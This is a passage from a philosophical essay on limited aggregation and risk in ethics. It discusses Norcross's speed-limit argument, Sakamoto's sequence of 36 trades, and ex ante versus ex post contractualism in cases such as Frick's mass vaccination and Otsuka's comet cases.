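Norcross also argues that trading lives for small benefits is less shocking than it sounds, because most people already accept it on the roads. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year. Few people think the government has a duty to impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. Anyone who thinks it does have that duty must explain why the limit shouldn't be 30, or why private cars should be allowed.

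He looks for a difference between this case and the headaches. Not knowing who will die because of a higher limit doesn't make the deaths more acceptable. If a few people survived a disaster in New York, a governor who killed them with a hydrogen bomb would be no better than one who had soldiers find them and write down their names first. The deaths from a higher limit are also not quite certain, but few people would feel better about the headache case if the victim had to play Russian roulette with a thousand-chamber gun with 999 chambers loaded.

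A government that keeps a high speed limit arguably lets people die rather than killing them. Norcross therefore changes the headache case so that it also involves letting someone die. Fred is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for a town's headaches when he passes a drowning baby. Most people would say he must stop, however many headaches the town will have.

A more promising difference is that drivers accept the risk. Norcross replies that many victims haven't accepted it. Some are children or pedestrians, some die from exhaust pollution, and some drive only because they have no other way to reach a shop or a doctor.

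A year later he made the argument more precise. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, compares three outcomes:

- One person dies.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
- Five million people each have a moderate headache for a day.

Norcross thinks one death is better than five million people each taking a small risk of death, because about five of them would die on average. According to Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013), Norcross puts the chance that nobody would die at less than one per cent. He also thinks the five million risks are better than five million headaches, because it is reasonable to drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller even though driving is slightly dangerous. If "better than" is transitive, one death is therefore better than five million headaches.

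People who compare claims can reject this inference. In the first comparison, five million people run a risk so that a stranger doesn't have to die, whereas in the second, each person runs a risk to get rid of their own headache. A driver who dies on the way to the pharmacy was taking a good bet, but the young adult whom the manager leaves to die gets nothing from other people's relief. Dougherty expects many non-consequentialists to reject the inference for a related reason, since they don't think a single scale of better and worse outcomes can capture everything that matters morally. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* likewise calls the argument ineffective against them.

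This reply works well for drivers but not for pedestrians, who may get nothing from somebody else's trip to the pharmacy. A limited aggregator who wants to defend ordinary driving also has to allow people to impose small risks on others for small benefits. Lazar allows this in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, where he holds that small benefits may outweigh a low enough risk of death to any one person, but not a high one. That fits common sense, though it leaves open what to say when millions of people impose such risks and somebody is almost certain to die.

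Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, observe that people feel differently about a policy that is sure to harm one particular person and a policy that spreads the same expected harm evenly over a population. Norcross thinks that such reactions explain why the road deaths trouble people less, but do not justify this attitude.

### Doubling the population

The chain argument passes through many kinds of harm, so a critic can always question one of the links. Economists have found a similar problem that arises with only two kinds of trade. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) ask whether tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. They prove that anyone who says no, and who also accepts that making several copies of a population never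 changes which of two outcomes is better, must give the worst-off person full priority, even when a tiny gain to the worst-off person means a substantial loss for any number of well-off people.

The condition about copying, which economists call replication invariance, looks harmless. If a policy is right for one town, it should also be right for two identical towns considered together.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, illustrate the problem with 500 people, 100 at a level of 0 and 400 at 200. A government policy raises one of the hundred to 3 and takes 1 from each of the 400. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might approve, however many well-off people there are. The government then does the same for each of the other ninety-nine, which leaves the hundred at 3 and the 400 at 100. Someone who approved of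 every step should regard this result as no worse than the starting point.

Suppose there are two possible outcomes for a group of five people. In the first, one person is at 3 and the other four are at 100. In the second, that person is at 0 and the other four are at 200. The second outcome seems better, because one person loses only 3 while each of the others gains 100. But a hundred copies of this group make up the population of 500, so the first outcome should be better after all.

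No single policy takes more than 1 from any well-off person, but together the hundred policies take half of what the well-off have. Fleurbaey and Tungodden describe a choice between two tyrannies: either tiny gains to many people can justify severe losses to the worst-off person, or tiny gains to the worst off can justify severe losses to many people.

### Thirty-six trades

Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, proves that giving up replication invariance isn't enough to avoid the problem if a fixed number of people can justify a small sacrifice by one person. His Proposition 1 doesn't mention copying.

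The proof uses two principles. Suppose the poverty line is 25 and people above 90 count as well off. Under the non-aggregation principle, a trade is acceptable if one of the worst-off people gains 10 and stays below the poverty line, while any number of the best-off people lose 1 each and stay well off. Sakamoto's printed formula also requires the person who gains to be the worst off afterwards. The proof has to drop this requirement, because somebody else is worse off after the first trade.

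Under the aggregation principle, a trade is acceptable if one person loses 1 and at least ten others gain 2 each. Sakamoto calls this quantitative aggregation because it depends on how many people gain.

In a population of 333 people, three are at 10 and 330 are at 100. The three take turns gaining 10, and each time the other 330 lose 1 each. Then each of the three gives up 1 eleven times, and each time a new group of ten from the 330 gains 2 each.

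| Stage | The three badly off people | The 330 others |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 10, 10 | All at 100 |
| After one gain | 20, 10, 10 | All at 99 |
| After two gains | 20, 20, 10 | All at 98 |
| After three gains | 20, 20, 20 | All at 97 |
| The first person has given up 11 | 9, 20, 20 | 110 at 99, 220 at 97 |
| The second person has given up 11 | 9, 9, 20 | 220 at 99, 110 at 97 |
| The third person has given up 11 | 9, 9, 9 | All at 99 |

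Each of the 36 trades is acceptable under one of the two principles, yet everyone ends up worse off by 1 than at the start. If "at least as good as" is transitive, the final outcome is at least as good as the first. But an outcome that is worse for everybody is surely worse.

Changing the figures wouldn't avoid this result. If the aggregation principle required a thousand people to gain instead of ten, for example, the same result would occur in a larger population.

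Voorhoeve's rule also approves all 36 trades. Suppose a unit of well-being counts twice as much for each of the three as for the others. A gain of 10 to one of the three then has a strength of 20. A loss of 1 to a well-off person is a twentieth as strong, so the 330 losses don't count. When one of the three later gives up 1, that loss has a strength of 2. Each of the ten people who benefit also has a claim of 2, so their claims count and together outweigh the loss by 20 to 2.

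Full aggregation avoids the trap because no single weight justifies both the early and the later trades. The extra weight for the three would have to be more than 33 to justify the first three trades and less than 20 to justify the 33 later ones. With no extra weight, each of the first three trades lowers total well-being by 320 and each later trade raises it by 19, so the full series lowers the total.

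Leximin approves the first three trades but refuses the rest, because it never lets a badly off person lose so that better-off people can gain. A fixed threshold can do the same if it gives losses below the poverty line priority over all gains to people who are already well off. But Fleurbaey and colleagues show that this would permit a government to reduce everyone else from well above the poverty line to the line itself to give a tiny benefit to one person below it.

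This is a worse problem for limited aggregation than the circles in the last section, where people could disagree about which of three programmes was best. Everyone affected by these trades has a reason to prefer the starting point, but a manager who follows the rule one trade at a time moves away from it.

### Counting shares instead of numbers

Sakamoto's solution, which he calls ratio aggregation, is to make the aggregation principle depend on the share of the population that gains. A small loss to one person is justified if, for example, at least half the population gains enough.

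With 333 people, a group of ten is about three per cent of the population, so the later trades no longer qualify. To qualify, each sacrifice would have to benefit at least 167 people. If the three still made all 33 sacrifices, the others would lose only 3 each and then gain more than 33 each on average. The three would end up slightly worse off, but the sequence would no longer harm everyone.

Sakamoto proves that ratio aggregation is compatible with priority for the badly off, provided that both principles use the same size of gain and the same size of loss. His example is a formula that takes the weighted average well-being of the whole population and subtracts the weighted total of how far people fall below the poverty line.

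This solution gives up replication invariance. Suppose the average and the total shortfall have equal weight, and one person in a group of ten is below the poverty line. A policy takes 1 from that person and gives the other nine people 2 each. The average rises by 1.7 and the shortfall grows by 1, so the policy is an improvement. With two such groups, the average still rises by 1.7 but the shortfall grows by 2, so the policy makes things worse, even though it affects each person the same way as before.

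Adding people whom the policy doesn't affect can also change the verdict, though it is hard to see why their presence should matter. If ten of them join the original group, the average rises by only 0.85, less than the shortfall of 1.

Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling, but suggest that inequality might be more alarming in a large population because more people suffer from it. That could justify giving more total weight to the badly off as their number grows, but it doesn't clearly justify giving more weight to each of them, especially when the number of well-off people has grown just as much. The reversal also resembles Horton's wards, where two good decisions became a bad one when the hospital combined them.

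The geometric Gini rule, an older proposal, has the same drawback. It gives each person's level twice the weight of the next better-off person's. It ranks one person at 3 and another at 10 above two people at 5, with weighted totals of 16 and 15. With two copies of each outcome, the ranking reverses, because the four people at 5 total 75 and the other four total 66.

Sakamoto thinks rules of this kind go badly wrong in large populations, because the weights shrink so quickly that most people hardly matter. He shows this with a milder version, in which each person's weight is about one per cent less than that of the next person down. Suppose a million people are all at 100. The rule would reject a policy that lowers one of them to 90 and raises 999,000 others to 300.

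His own formula avoids this result, but with a weight of 0.2 on the shortfall and 0.8 on the average, it allows one person to fall from the poverty line to 100 below it so that everyone else can rise from 100 to 200. Sakamoto calls such a judgement morbid. He suggests limiting how much weight additional gains to well-off people can have, but admits that great gains to people above a certain level would then be almost worthless.

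### Judging the whole sequence

The remaining option is to keep both kinds of trade and deny that someone who approves every step must approve the result. Larry Temkin defends this for outcomes. He starts with a very long life that includes two years of torture. Replacing the torture with a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long seems to make the life worse. Each further step of this kind also seems to make it worse, until the only pain left is a mild hangnail that lasts more than 32 million years. Yet Temkin thinks the life with the hangnail is better than the life with the torture.

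Norcross doubts that anyone can judge such a life, since two years out of 32 million is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes out of eighty years. He also points out that a life of tasteless food, tedious work and bad relationships might not be worth living, and would then be worse than a life that is worth living despite two years of torture. This is a fair reason to distrust Temkin's example, but not Sakamoto's, which requires only 333 people and no unimaginable pain.

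Refusing to add claims across people doesn't solve the problem either, as Otsuka's case of the doctor with three pills showed. Fleurbaey and colleagues find the same kind of circle in a version of pairwise comparison that gives priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each person's level. Here is one of their examples, with letters added.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
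|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 15 |

In the move from A to B, the first person gains 1 and the third loses about 0.88. In the move from B to C, the second person gains 1 and the third loses about 0.25. The strongest individual claim supports the move in each case. But from A to C, the third person loses about 1.13, which is more than either of the others gains, so A is better than C.

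Two acceptable losses to one person add up to an unacceptable one. The same is true of Sakamoto's 330 well-off people, who each lose 1 three times and get back only 2. A manager can see that the 36 trades leave everyone worse off by looking at each person's gains and losses over the whole sequence, without deciding which claims are relevant to which others.

For outcomes, this means that a series of improvements can make things worse, which Fleurbaey and colleagues consider too serious a drawback. It is easier to accept for decisions. They describe a rule under which a person's complaint about an option depends on the best he or she could have had under any available option. With all three outcomes in the table available, the rule selects B, where the largest complaint is 1 and the next is 0.88. If A is removed, the rule selects C, even though A would not have been chosen anyway. Two of the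 three people who wrote the paper reject such reversals, and the third thinks they can be acceptable.

Lazar treats a circle as a tie. He imagines that Alf has poisoned Billie, Billie has poisoned Celeste and Celeste has poisoned Alf. Alf has enough antidote for one person. Each has a duty to give it to the person they poisoned, so if they considered only these duties, they would pass the bottle round until all three died. Lazar thinks they should recognise that their duties cancel out, and then draw lots. When claims go in a circle, he would similarly set them aside and choose the option with the most weighted well-being. In Sakamoto's case, that means staying at the start, if a unit of well-being counts twice as much for the three people who could be helped. This is consistent, but it gives none of those three the help that seemed so clearly justified at first.

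A manager could instead compare each complete plan with the starting point. On the figures above, if the manager helps one of the three, each well-off person loses 1, which is too little to count. If the manager helps two, each well-off person loses 2. That is exactly a tenth of what each of the two gains, so the losses count, and they easily outweigh the gains. The manager should therefore help only one person.

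That answer is partly believable, because people who have already made several small sacrifices can reasonably object to another. But the second badly-off person has as strong a case as the first, so the manager would have to draw lots. The answer also depends on where the sequence begins. A new manager who arrives after the first trade and treats the current position as the starting point would help another person, and so would the next manager.

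I think judging whole sequences is still the best choice for someone who wants to keep limited aggregation, because it avoids the worst result and only requires a decision-maker to remember what people have already given up. It is much less useful when no one controls the whole sequence, such as when many organisations each take a little influence from the same people. Each organisation could use the rule to defend its own trade, and nobody could stop the sequence at the right point.

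## Should a risk be judged by each person's chances?

In most of the cases so far, the manager knew what each person would suffer. An official who raises a speed limit, as in Norcross's example, knows only how likely people are to be harmed, and must first decide how strong a claim a risk of harm gives the people who face it.

Under the ex ante method, a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Its strength is the strength the complaint would have if the harm were certain, multiplied by the probability of the harm. If a claim to avoid certain death has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death has a strength of 1. The ex post method instead gives a full-strength complaint to whoever will suffer the harm, even if nobody can yet tell who that is.

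James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they judge complaints ex post, they can hardly justify most public policy, because nearly every large project harms somebody. If they judge complaints ex ante, it is unclear how their theory differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James prefers the ex ante method. Scanlon used the ex post method in 1998 but later changed his mind, and Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, notes that Scanlon credited the change to an early version of an article by Johann Frick.

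### A million children

Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) contains a case called Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill a million young children unless they are vaccinated, and officials can produce only one of two vaccines. With the first, every child survives, but the virus paralyses one of each child's legs, leaving them all on crutches for life. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting no protection and dying. Each child's outcome under the second vaccine is independent of the others'.

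About a thousand children will die if officials choose the second vaccine. The chance that none will die, written as a decimal, begins with more than 400 zeros. Yet every child has reason to prefer this vaccine. Rüger values life in full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine then guarantees a child called Ann a value of 8, while the second gives her an expected value of 9.99. With other figures, the second vaccine is still better for Ann unless a paralysed leg would take away less than a thousandth of the value of her life.

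If Ann were the only child at risk, anyone who cared about her would choose the second vaccine. If we add another child in the same position, whose treatment doesn't make Ann worse off, the second vaccine is better for that child too, and so on up to the millionth child. Frick therefore treats the policy as a million separate gambles, each worth taking for the child concerned. If officials choose the second vaccine, they can tell every family, whatever happens, that they did what was best for its child on the information they had, which they could not say if they chose the first.

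### When the victims are known

Frick compared this with a vaccine that protects 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for the other thousand, whom officials have already identified by their genes. About as many children die as before, but a thousand families now know that the vaccine will not protect their child.

| Vaccine | Expected deaths | Each child's prospects | Expected total | Frick's ranking |
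|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 9.99 for every child | 9.99 million | Best |
| Paralyses one leg | 0 | 8 for every child | 8 million | Second |
| Fails for known children | 1,000 | 10 for 999,000 children, 0 for 1,000 | 9.99 million | Worst |

A full aggregator sees no difference between the first and last rows. The ex ante method treats them very differently, because a child who is certain to die has an undiscounted complaint. As Rüger notes, that child would otherwise live with a paralysed leg rather than in full health, so the complaint is about losing 8, not 10. Each of the other children would lose only 2 by getting the vaccine that paralyses a leg. Frick compares these complaints one at a time, so the complaints of the children who are certain to die prevail.

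A limited aggregator might disagree about this last comparison. With a cut-off of one tenth, a loss of 2 counts against a loss of 8, so 999,000 paralysed legs easily outweigh a thousand deaths. To agree with Frick, a limited aggregator would have to hold that a paralysed leg is irrelevant to a death. The risky vaccine is still better than the one with known victims, because with it each of the other children would lose only a hundredth of a point.

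### One stage at a time

Scanlon's original reason for rejecting the ex ante method was that it seemed to permit terrible rules. Suppose a rule allows a government to pick a few citizens at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the experiments would lead to enough cures, everybody might have better prospects under this rule before the draw.

As Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Frick answers with his decomposition test. It divides a policy into stages, rather than into a separate gamble for each person, and requires officials to be able to justify each action to every person at the time they carry it out. The draw may pass, but the experiments fail because by then the subject faces near-certain harm and gains nothing from going on. The risky vaccine passes because the only thing officials do to a child is give the injection,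 which is still a good bet for the child at that moment.

The test also makes sense of a pair of cases from Frances Kamm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A city could let ambulances speed, which would save five patients for every pedestrian killed. It could also forbid ambulance drivers to brake for a pedestrian if the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second. Both policies might improve everyone's prospects in advance, but a driver who refuses to brake can't justify this to the pedestrian.

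### Numbers without addition

Frick calls his approach counting the numbers without aggregating, and on it numbers matter because they change each person's odds. Suppose a health service must adopt a policy for cases in which it can save either one patient from death or a hundred from paralysis. Anyone who might someday be a patient is a hundred times more likely to be among the hundred than to be the one. As Suikkanen points out, an ex ante contractualist can therefore favour saving the hundred without adding one person's complaint to another's.

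Rüger thinks this brings back the kind of trade contractualists wanted to rule out. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. The villain asks a bystander whether to shoot at the ordinary box, which will kill a woman called Zeta, or at all the others, where flying debris will permanently disfigure the hostages and lower the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander refuses to choose, everyone dies.

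When the bystander can see Zeta, a contractualist compares her loss of 10 with any other hostage's loss of 0.5 and saves her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the ordinary one. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, so each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62. If he shoots at the others, they are worth 9.52. All 26 therefore have reason to want him to shoot at the ordinary box, and on the ex ante method the bystander should let Zeta die.

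With 20 hostages behind heavy glass, the two options are equally good for everyone, and with 19 the bystander should save Zeta. Adding up the losses gives the same threshold, because twenty losses of 0.5 equal one loss of 10. When everybody has the same chances, choosing what is best for each person leads to the same decision as adding up everyone's losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that ex ante contractualism may collapse into utilitarianism in such cases.

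The same thing happens with headaches. Suppose one unidentified person in a population of a billion has appendicitis, and the manager can either save that person or spare everyone else a headache. On the earlier estimate that about 220,000 headaches equal the loss of sixty years of life, each person's prospects are much better if the manager prevents the headaches. A limited aggregator who judges claims by each person's chances would have to let someone die to prevent the headaches, unless the manager can find out who is ill.

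Frick can fairly deny that this adds people's complaints together, since each person weighs a small risk to himself against a headache of his own. Rüger replies that the number of hostages still determines whether Zeta lives, although it doesn't change what she or anyone else will suffer. This is a good objection to the view that numbers should never matter in this way. A limited aggregator who lets people take small risks for small benefits can answer it more easily, but still has to explain why Zeta should die because the glass is opaque.

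### What the chooser happens to know

Rüger also changes the vaccine case to test this dependence on knowledge. The new vaccine is certain to fail for exactly a thousand children, who have a particular gene. Officials tested all the children, but a computer failure destroyed the results before anyone saw the names. As far as anyone knows, the vaccine has a 999 in 1,000 chance of working for each child, so on Frick's method it is as acceptable as the risky one. If the officials recover the data, the vaccine becomes unacceptable on that method.

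Suppose a second vaccine would fail for a different, equally unknown thousand children. The officials pick one of the two at random, then recover the data showing which children it would fail. On the ex ante method they should switch, because they still don't know which children the other vaccine would fail. Rüger plausibly objects that switching would arbitrarily favour one thousand children over another. An official who wanted to use the first vaccine would also have a motive to leave the computer broken.

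Frick anticipated part of this problem. He thought officials could go ahead if identifying the doomed children would be extremely expensive, because they only have to spend a reasonable amount on finding out more about each child. This suggests they aren't permitted to skip a cheap test just to stay ignorant. But it doesn't explain why knowing which children will die should matter once officials know that a thousand are already certain to die.

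Frick's main argument for treating unknown victims differently concerns Clara, the only child facing a choice between the first two vaccines. If her parents choose the risky vaccine and she dies, she was unlucky, but nobody wronged her. As Suikkanen reports, Frick asks why a child who dies in the mass programme should have a complaint that Clara lacks. The only difference is that somebody else would probably have died if this child had survived. In Frick's view, strengthening the child's complaint for that reason means adding up complaints from different possible futures. This argument is persuasive when each child really has a good chance, but less so when the vaccine was never going to work for a particular child.

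### The trapped miner

The separate gambles justify a policy only when it improves everyone's prospects. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that many routine activities don't meet this condition, because some people bear the risks while others get the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with air travel. One reply is that he still benefits from a broader principle that lets people live as they choose, even if this puts others at slight risk.

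Frick discusses a sharper conflict, in which a trapped miner will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for a hundred other workers, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. On average, the safety measures would save two lives, while the rescue would save one. But if the choice were between the trapped miner and a single worker whose risk would fall by two percentage points, everybody would save the miner. None of the hundred has a stronger claim than that single worker, so Frick concludes that the rescue should go ahead.

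Rüger objects that this doesn't show that identified people matter more than statistical victims. The trapped miner takes priority because his claim is the strongest, not because we know who he is. The argument therefore can't justify treating Zeta differently when the glass is clear.

Frick himself thinks the ex ante method gives the wrong answer if there are a thousand other workers, since twenty of them would be expected to die. Once enough workers are at risk, he says, the rescuers should let the trapped miner die, and contractualists need another principle that takes account of how many lives are lost. Rüger objects that if Frick can appeal to overall well-being whenever his theory gives a bad answer, defenders of the ex post method can do the same, and it becomes hard to say what either theory adds.

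Whether limited aggregation can supply the missing principle depends on the size of each risk. If a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to a two-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death has a strength of 2, well below the cut-off of 10. The workers' claims then don't count against the trapped miner's, even if there are a million workers and 20,000 of them would be expected to die.

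A case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau shows how group size can matter. An unexploded mine in a field is certain to injure one of a hundred labourers unless someone removes it. One person can do so, but will catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. If that person's complaint about pneumonia has a strength of 1, each labourer's complaint about a 1 per cent risk of injury has a strength of 0.1. On a strict comparison of single complaints, the person may therefore leave the mine in place, which most people would find wrong. A limited aggregator with a cut-off of one tenth can count the labourers' risks, which are exactly at the cut-off and together outweigh the pneumonia by 10 to 1. But with two hundred labourers in the field, each person's risk is halved and falls below the cut-off, although the mine is still certain to injure someone.

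### Dust, Wheel, Guns and Gas

Otsuka's *Risking Life and Limb* uses a sequence of cases to distinguish different kinds of risk. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) retells the sequence and adds another case. In the first case, Dust, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States. The government can stop the pathogen in two ways, each with a harmful side effect. One would cause Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, to lose a leg. The other would send a dust cloud over the forty million people of California and kill exactly one of them, an unidentified person with a rare genetic trait.

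Each Californian's risk of dying is one in forty million, so each has a very weak complaint on the ex ante method. Bob's complaint about losing his leg is much stronger. The method therefore seems to imply that the government should send the dust to California, knowing that it will kill someone, but most people would rather let Bob lose his leg.

Adding up the forty million small complaints would give the right answer here, but the same method would let the football viewers outweigh the injured man in the transmitter room. Otsuka distinguishes the two cases because no viewer suffers everyone's combined loss, whereas one Californian will suffer the whole harm.

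The later cases keep each Californian's risk and the expected number of deaths the same, but change how the risk comes about.

| Case | The danger to Californians | Frick's method | Steuwer's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | One person with a genetic trait is sure to die | Save Bob's leg | Save the Californian |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel drops a ball on one person at random | Save Bob's leg | Save Bob's leg |
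| Guns | Each person has a separate 1 in 40 million chance of being shot | Save Bob's leg | Save Bob's leg |
| Gas | There is a 1 in 40 million chance that everybody dies | Save Bob's leg | Save Bob's leg |

In Guns, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person dies and a 26 per cent chance that at least two do. Otsuka would protect the Californians in Wheel as well as in Dust, because in both cases the government knows that one of them will die.

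### Counting only objective chances

Steuwer draws the line between Dust and Wheel. In Dust, "the Californian with the genetic trait" refers to the same person whatever the government does. That person's risk is 100 per cent, and the official estimate of one in forty million reflects only ignorance. In Wheel, it is not yet settled whom the ball will hit. Steuwer would therefore discount a complaint only by the objective chance of the harm, meaning how open the outcome really is, and never by what the chooser doesn't know.

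This deals with Rüger's cases, because Zeta is already in the ordinary box and the thousand children already have the gene, so their complaints keep their full strength. Contractualists ask what the government could justify to someone, not what it can actually say to them, so it makes no difference whether the government knows the person's name and address.

Steuwer illustrates the point with a doctor who has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease X and the other has disease Y, but the doctor doesn't know which is which and must give both the same treatment. If the doctor thinks of them by name, each has a fifty-fifty chance of either disease, and their interests seem to coincide. But if the doctor thinks of them as "the patient with disease X" and "the patient with disease Y", it is obvious that helping one may mean harming the other.

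The view also limits Frick's argument from separate gambles. When a vaccine fails because of a gene, some parents would refuse it if they knew all the facts about their child. When it fails because of a random mutation after the injection, even fully informed parents would take the gamble. Steuwer calls the victims in the first case doomed and those in the second luckless. He compares this to a lottery, where people who lose have less to complain about if they really could have won.

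Frick and Rüger both doubt that this difference matters morally. Rüger adds that objective chances may not exist, because if physics fixes every event in advance, all victims are doomed. Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. A complete history of people, cars and coins that left out their particles wouldn't settle who will die in next year's traffic or how the next coin will land. He thinks this is the level that matters for deciding what to do, because people can choose to toss a coin but can't choose to toss it with exactly the force that produces heads.

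Even if that is right, the distinction between objective chance and ignorance can give odd results. Steuwer accepts that a coin's odds are objective before the toss but a matter of ignorance once it has landed and a hand covers it. Suppose the wheel has already picked its victim and the result is in a sealed envelope. On this view, the government should save the Californian, but if the wheel will spin tomorrow, it should save Bob's leg. The number of deaths and what anyone knows about who will die are the same in both cases, so the difference seems too slight to decide between a life and a leg.

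Steuwer's story about bomber pilots has a similar weakness. At an air base in the Second World War, pilots supposedly had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Commanders rejected a plan to load half the planes with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, which would have killed half the pilots for certain and spared the rest. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if nobody knew which planes had the bombs. But a pilot who wants to live might well choose a one in two chance over one in four, whether or not someone has already loaded the planes.

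### Ten balls instead of one

Steuwer's method still gives little protection to people who turn out to be unlucky. Suppose the wheel drops ten balls and kills ten Californians. Each person's risk is still only one in four million, so under his method the government should save Bob's leg. Steuwer accepts this. He argues that each Californian would have a duty to run such a small risk for Bob, for example by calling an ambulance that might skid and kill the caller, so none of them can complain if the government saves his leg. This argument extends Voorhoeve's permission test from harms to risks.

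He also rejects the suggestion that death is so serious that even a small risk of it should always count against a lost leg. If it did, it would be hard to explain why nobody should interrupt a match that a million people are watching to spare one person a one in forty million risk of death.

Steuwer says that limited aggregation makes the bias against statistical victims much weaker, but with a cut-off of one tenth it helps very little. If losing a leg has a strength of 20, a risk of death counts against it only at 2 per cent or more. In a population of forty million, the government would have to save the leg until the expected number of deaths reached 800,000. Even with a cut-off of one thousandth, the figure would be 8,000. Steuwer allows that so many deaths could override what the government owes Bob, just as many philosophers would allow violating a right to prevent a catastrophe. He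 badly needs this exception, which is much the same as the one Frick makes for the miners.

### Who decides, and how often

The ex ante method has one clear advantage when a decision can be divided among many people. Steuwer imagines that polluted groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this, but would give each person an independent one in forty million chance of dying. Each Californian should want the chemical, whether the state decides for everyone or each county decides for itself. On the ex post method, the answer may depend on who decides, because somebody in the state will probably die, while the chance of a death in a county of 450,000 people is only about 1 per cent.

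Judging risks one decision at a time raises a different problem. James observes that the risk of killing someone on one trip to the shop may be too small for a driver to consider, while a regulator who can see thousands of trips should consider it. Risks also add up for the person who bears them. If a thousand chemicals each give someone a one in 40 million chance of dying, her total risk is about one in 40,000. An official who examines each chemical separately may find every risk too small to count. But because all the risks fall on the same person, she could object to them together without adding anyone else's complaint to her own.

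## Should a risk be judged by the harm someone will suffer?

On the ex post method, the one Californian whom the dust cloud would kill has a full-strength complaint, 100 on the scale used so far. Officials can still apply the method before they act, by looking at the pattern of harm they expect and asking whether they could justify the policy to whoever ends up worst off.

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau gave the usual reason for judging a risk by the harm someone will suffer. If we know that a rule will harm somebody, that person's complaint is no weaker because we don't know who it will be. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, quotes an early passage in which Scanlon imagined a rule that a self-interested person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The rule leaves a few people, whom he called the Losers, extremely badly off. If another rule would leave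 nobody nearly so badly off, the Losers seem to have a reasonable objection, and telling them that the rule was a good bet doesn't answer it.

Fried doubts that contractualism itself requires judging a risk by the harm someone will suffer. Suppose Jane agrees that rescuers should save five people rather than one, then learns that she is the one. She is the same person at both times, so the rule that only individuals can complain doesn't settle whether we should ask her before or after she finds out. Fried seems right. The ex post method also needs the premise that officials owe the person who bears the whole loss a justification that still works afterwards.

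### Flight paths

Suppose a hundred million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has an independent one-in-a-million chance, over a lifetime, of being killed by a part falling off an aeroplane. About a hundred of them will die, and the chance that none will is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Suppose also that each traveller's loss from a ban on flying would have a strength of 1.

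| Method | Complaint against flying | Complaint against a ban | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, one complaint at a time | 0.0001 | 1 | Allow flying |
| Ex post, one complaint at a time | 100 | 1 | Ban flying |
| Ex post, limited aggregation with a cut-off of one tenth | 100 for each victim | 1 each, too weak to count | Ban flying |
| Full aggregation | 10,000 in total | 1 for each traveller | Allow flying if more than 10,000 people travel |

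On the ex post method, the number of people who fly makes no difference. Elizabeth Ashford, who first used air travel as an example, objected that avoiding everything that puts outsiders at risk would be extremely burdensome. In *The demandingness of Scanlon’s contractualism* (2003), she argues that the theory would remain exceedingly demanding in any state of the world that people could realistically bring about.

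Fried makes the objection more general. A new bridge will probably kill a construction worker, and a chickenpox vaccine may kill a patient. If each victim could foresee the harm and veto the policy, someone could veto almost any policy, which the philosopher John Broome called moral gridlock. Fried thinks the ex ante method has the opposite fault, since it usually amounts to full aggregation. Her later chapter, *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, concludes that switching to that method creates equally serious problems.

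Scanlon knew that his theory might forbid too much. He would interrupt the football broadcast to free Jones, but he would also let a company build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. He required the builders to take adequate precautions, but these only reduce the number of injuries and don't weaken the complaint of a worker who gets hurt anyway.

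Scanlon also said that the workers' injuries would be accidental, whereas leaving Jones in pain means withholding help from someone who needs it. Fried suspects that Scanlon was really relying on a difference between certain and uncertain harm, which depends on how we describe an act. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive it, we can describe the same injections as very unlikely to kill any particular patient or as likely to kill about ten people.

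### What a ban would cost

One reply is that contractualists judge general principles, so they should compare the victim's death with a whole life without air travel, not with one missed holiday. Some people would lose their careers or hardly ever see their families. If such a loss has a strength of 10, it is still much weaker than a complaint about death, so comparing complaints one by one favours the ban. But a limited aggregator can count such losses, and if a little over a thousand people suffered them, they would together outweigh the hundred deaths.

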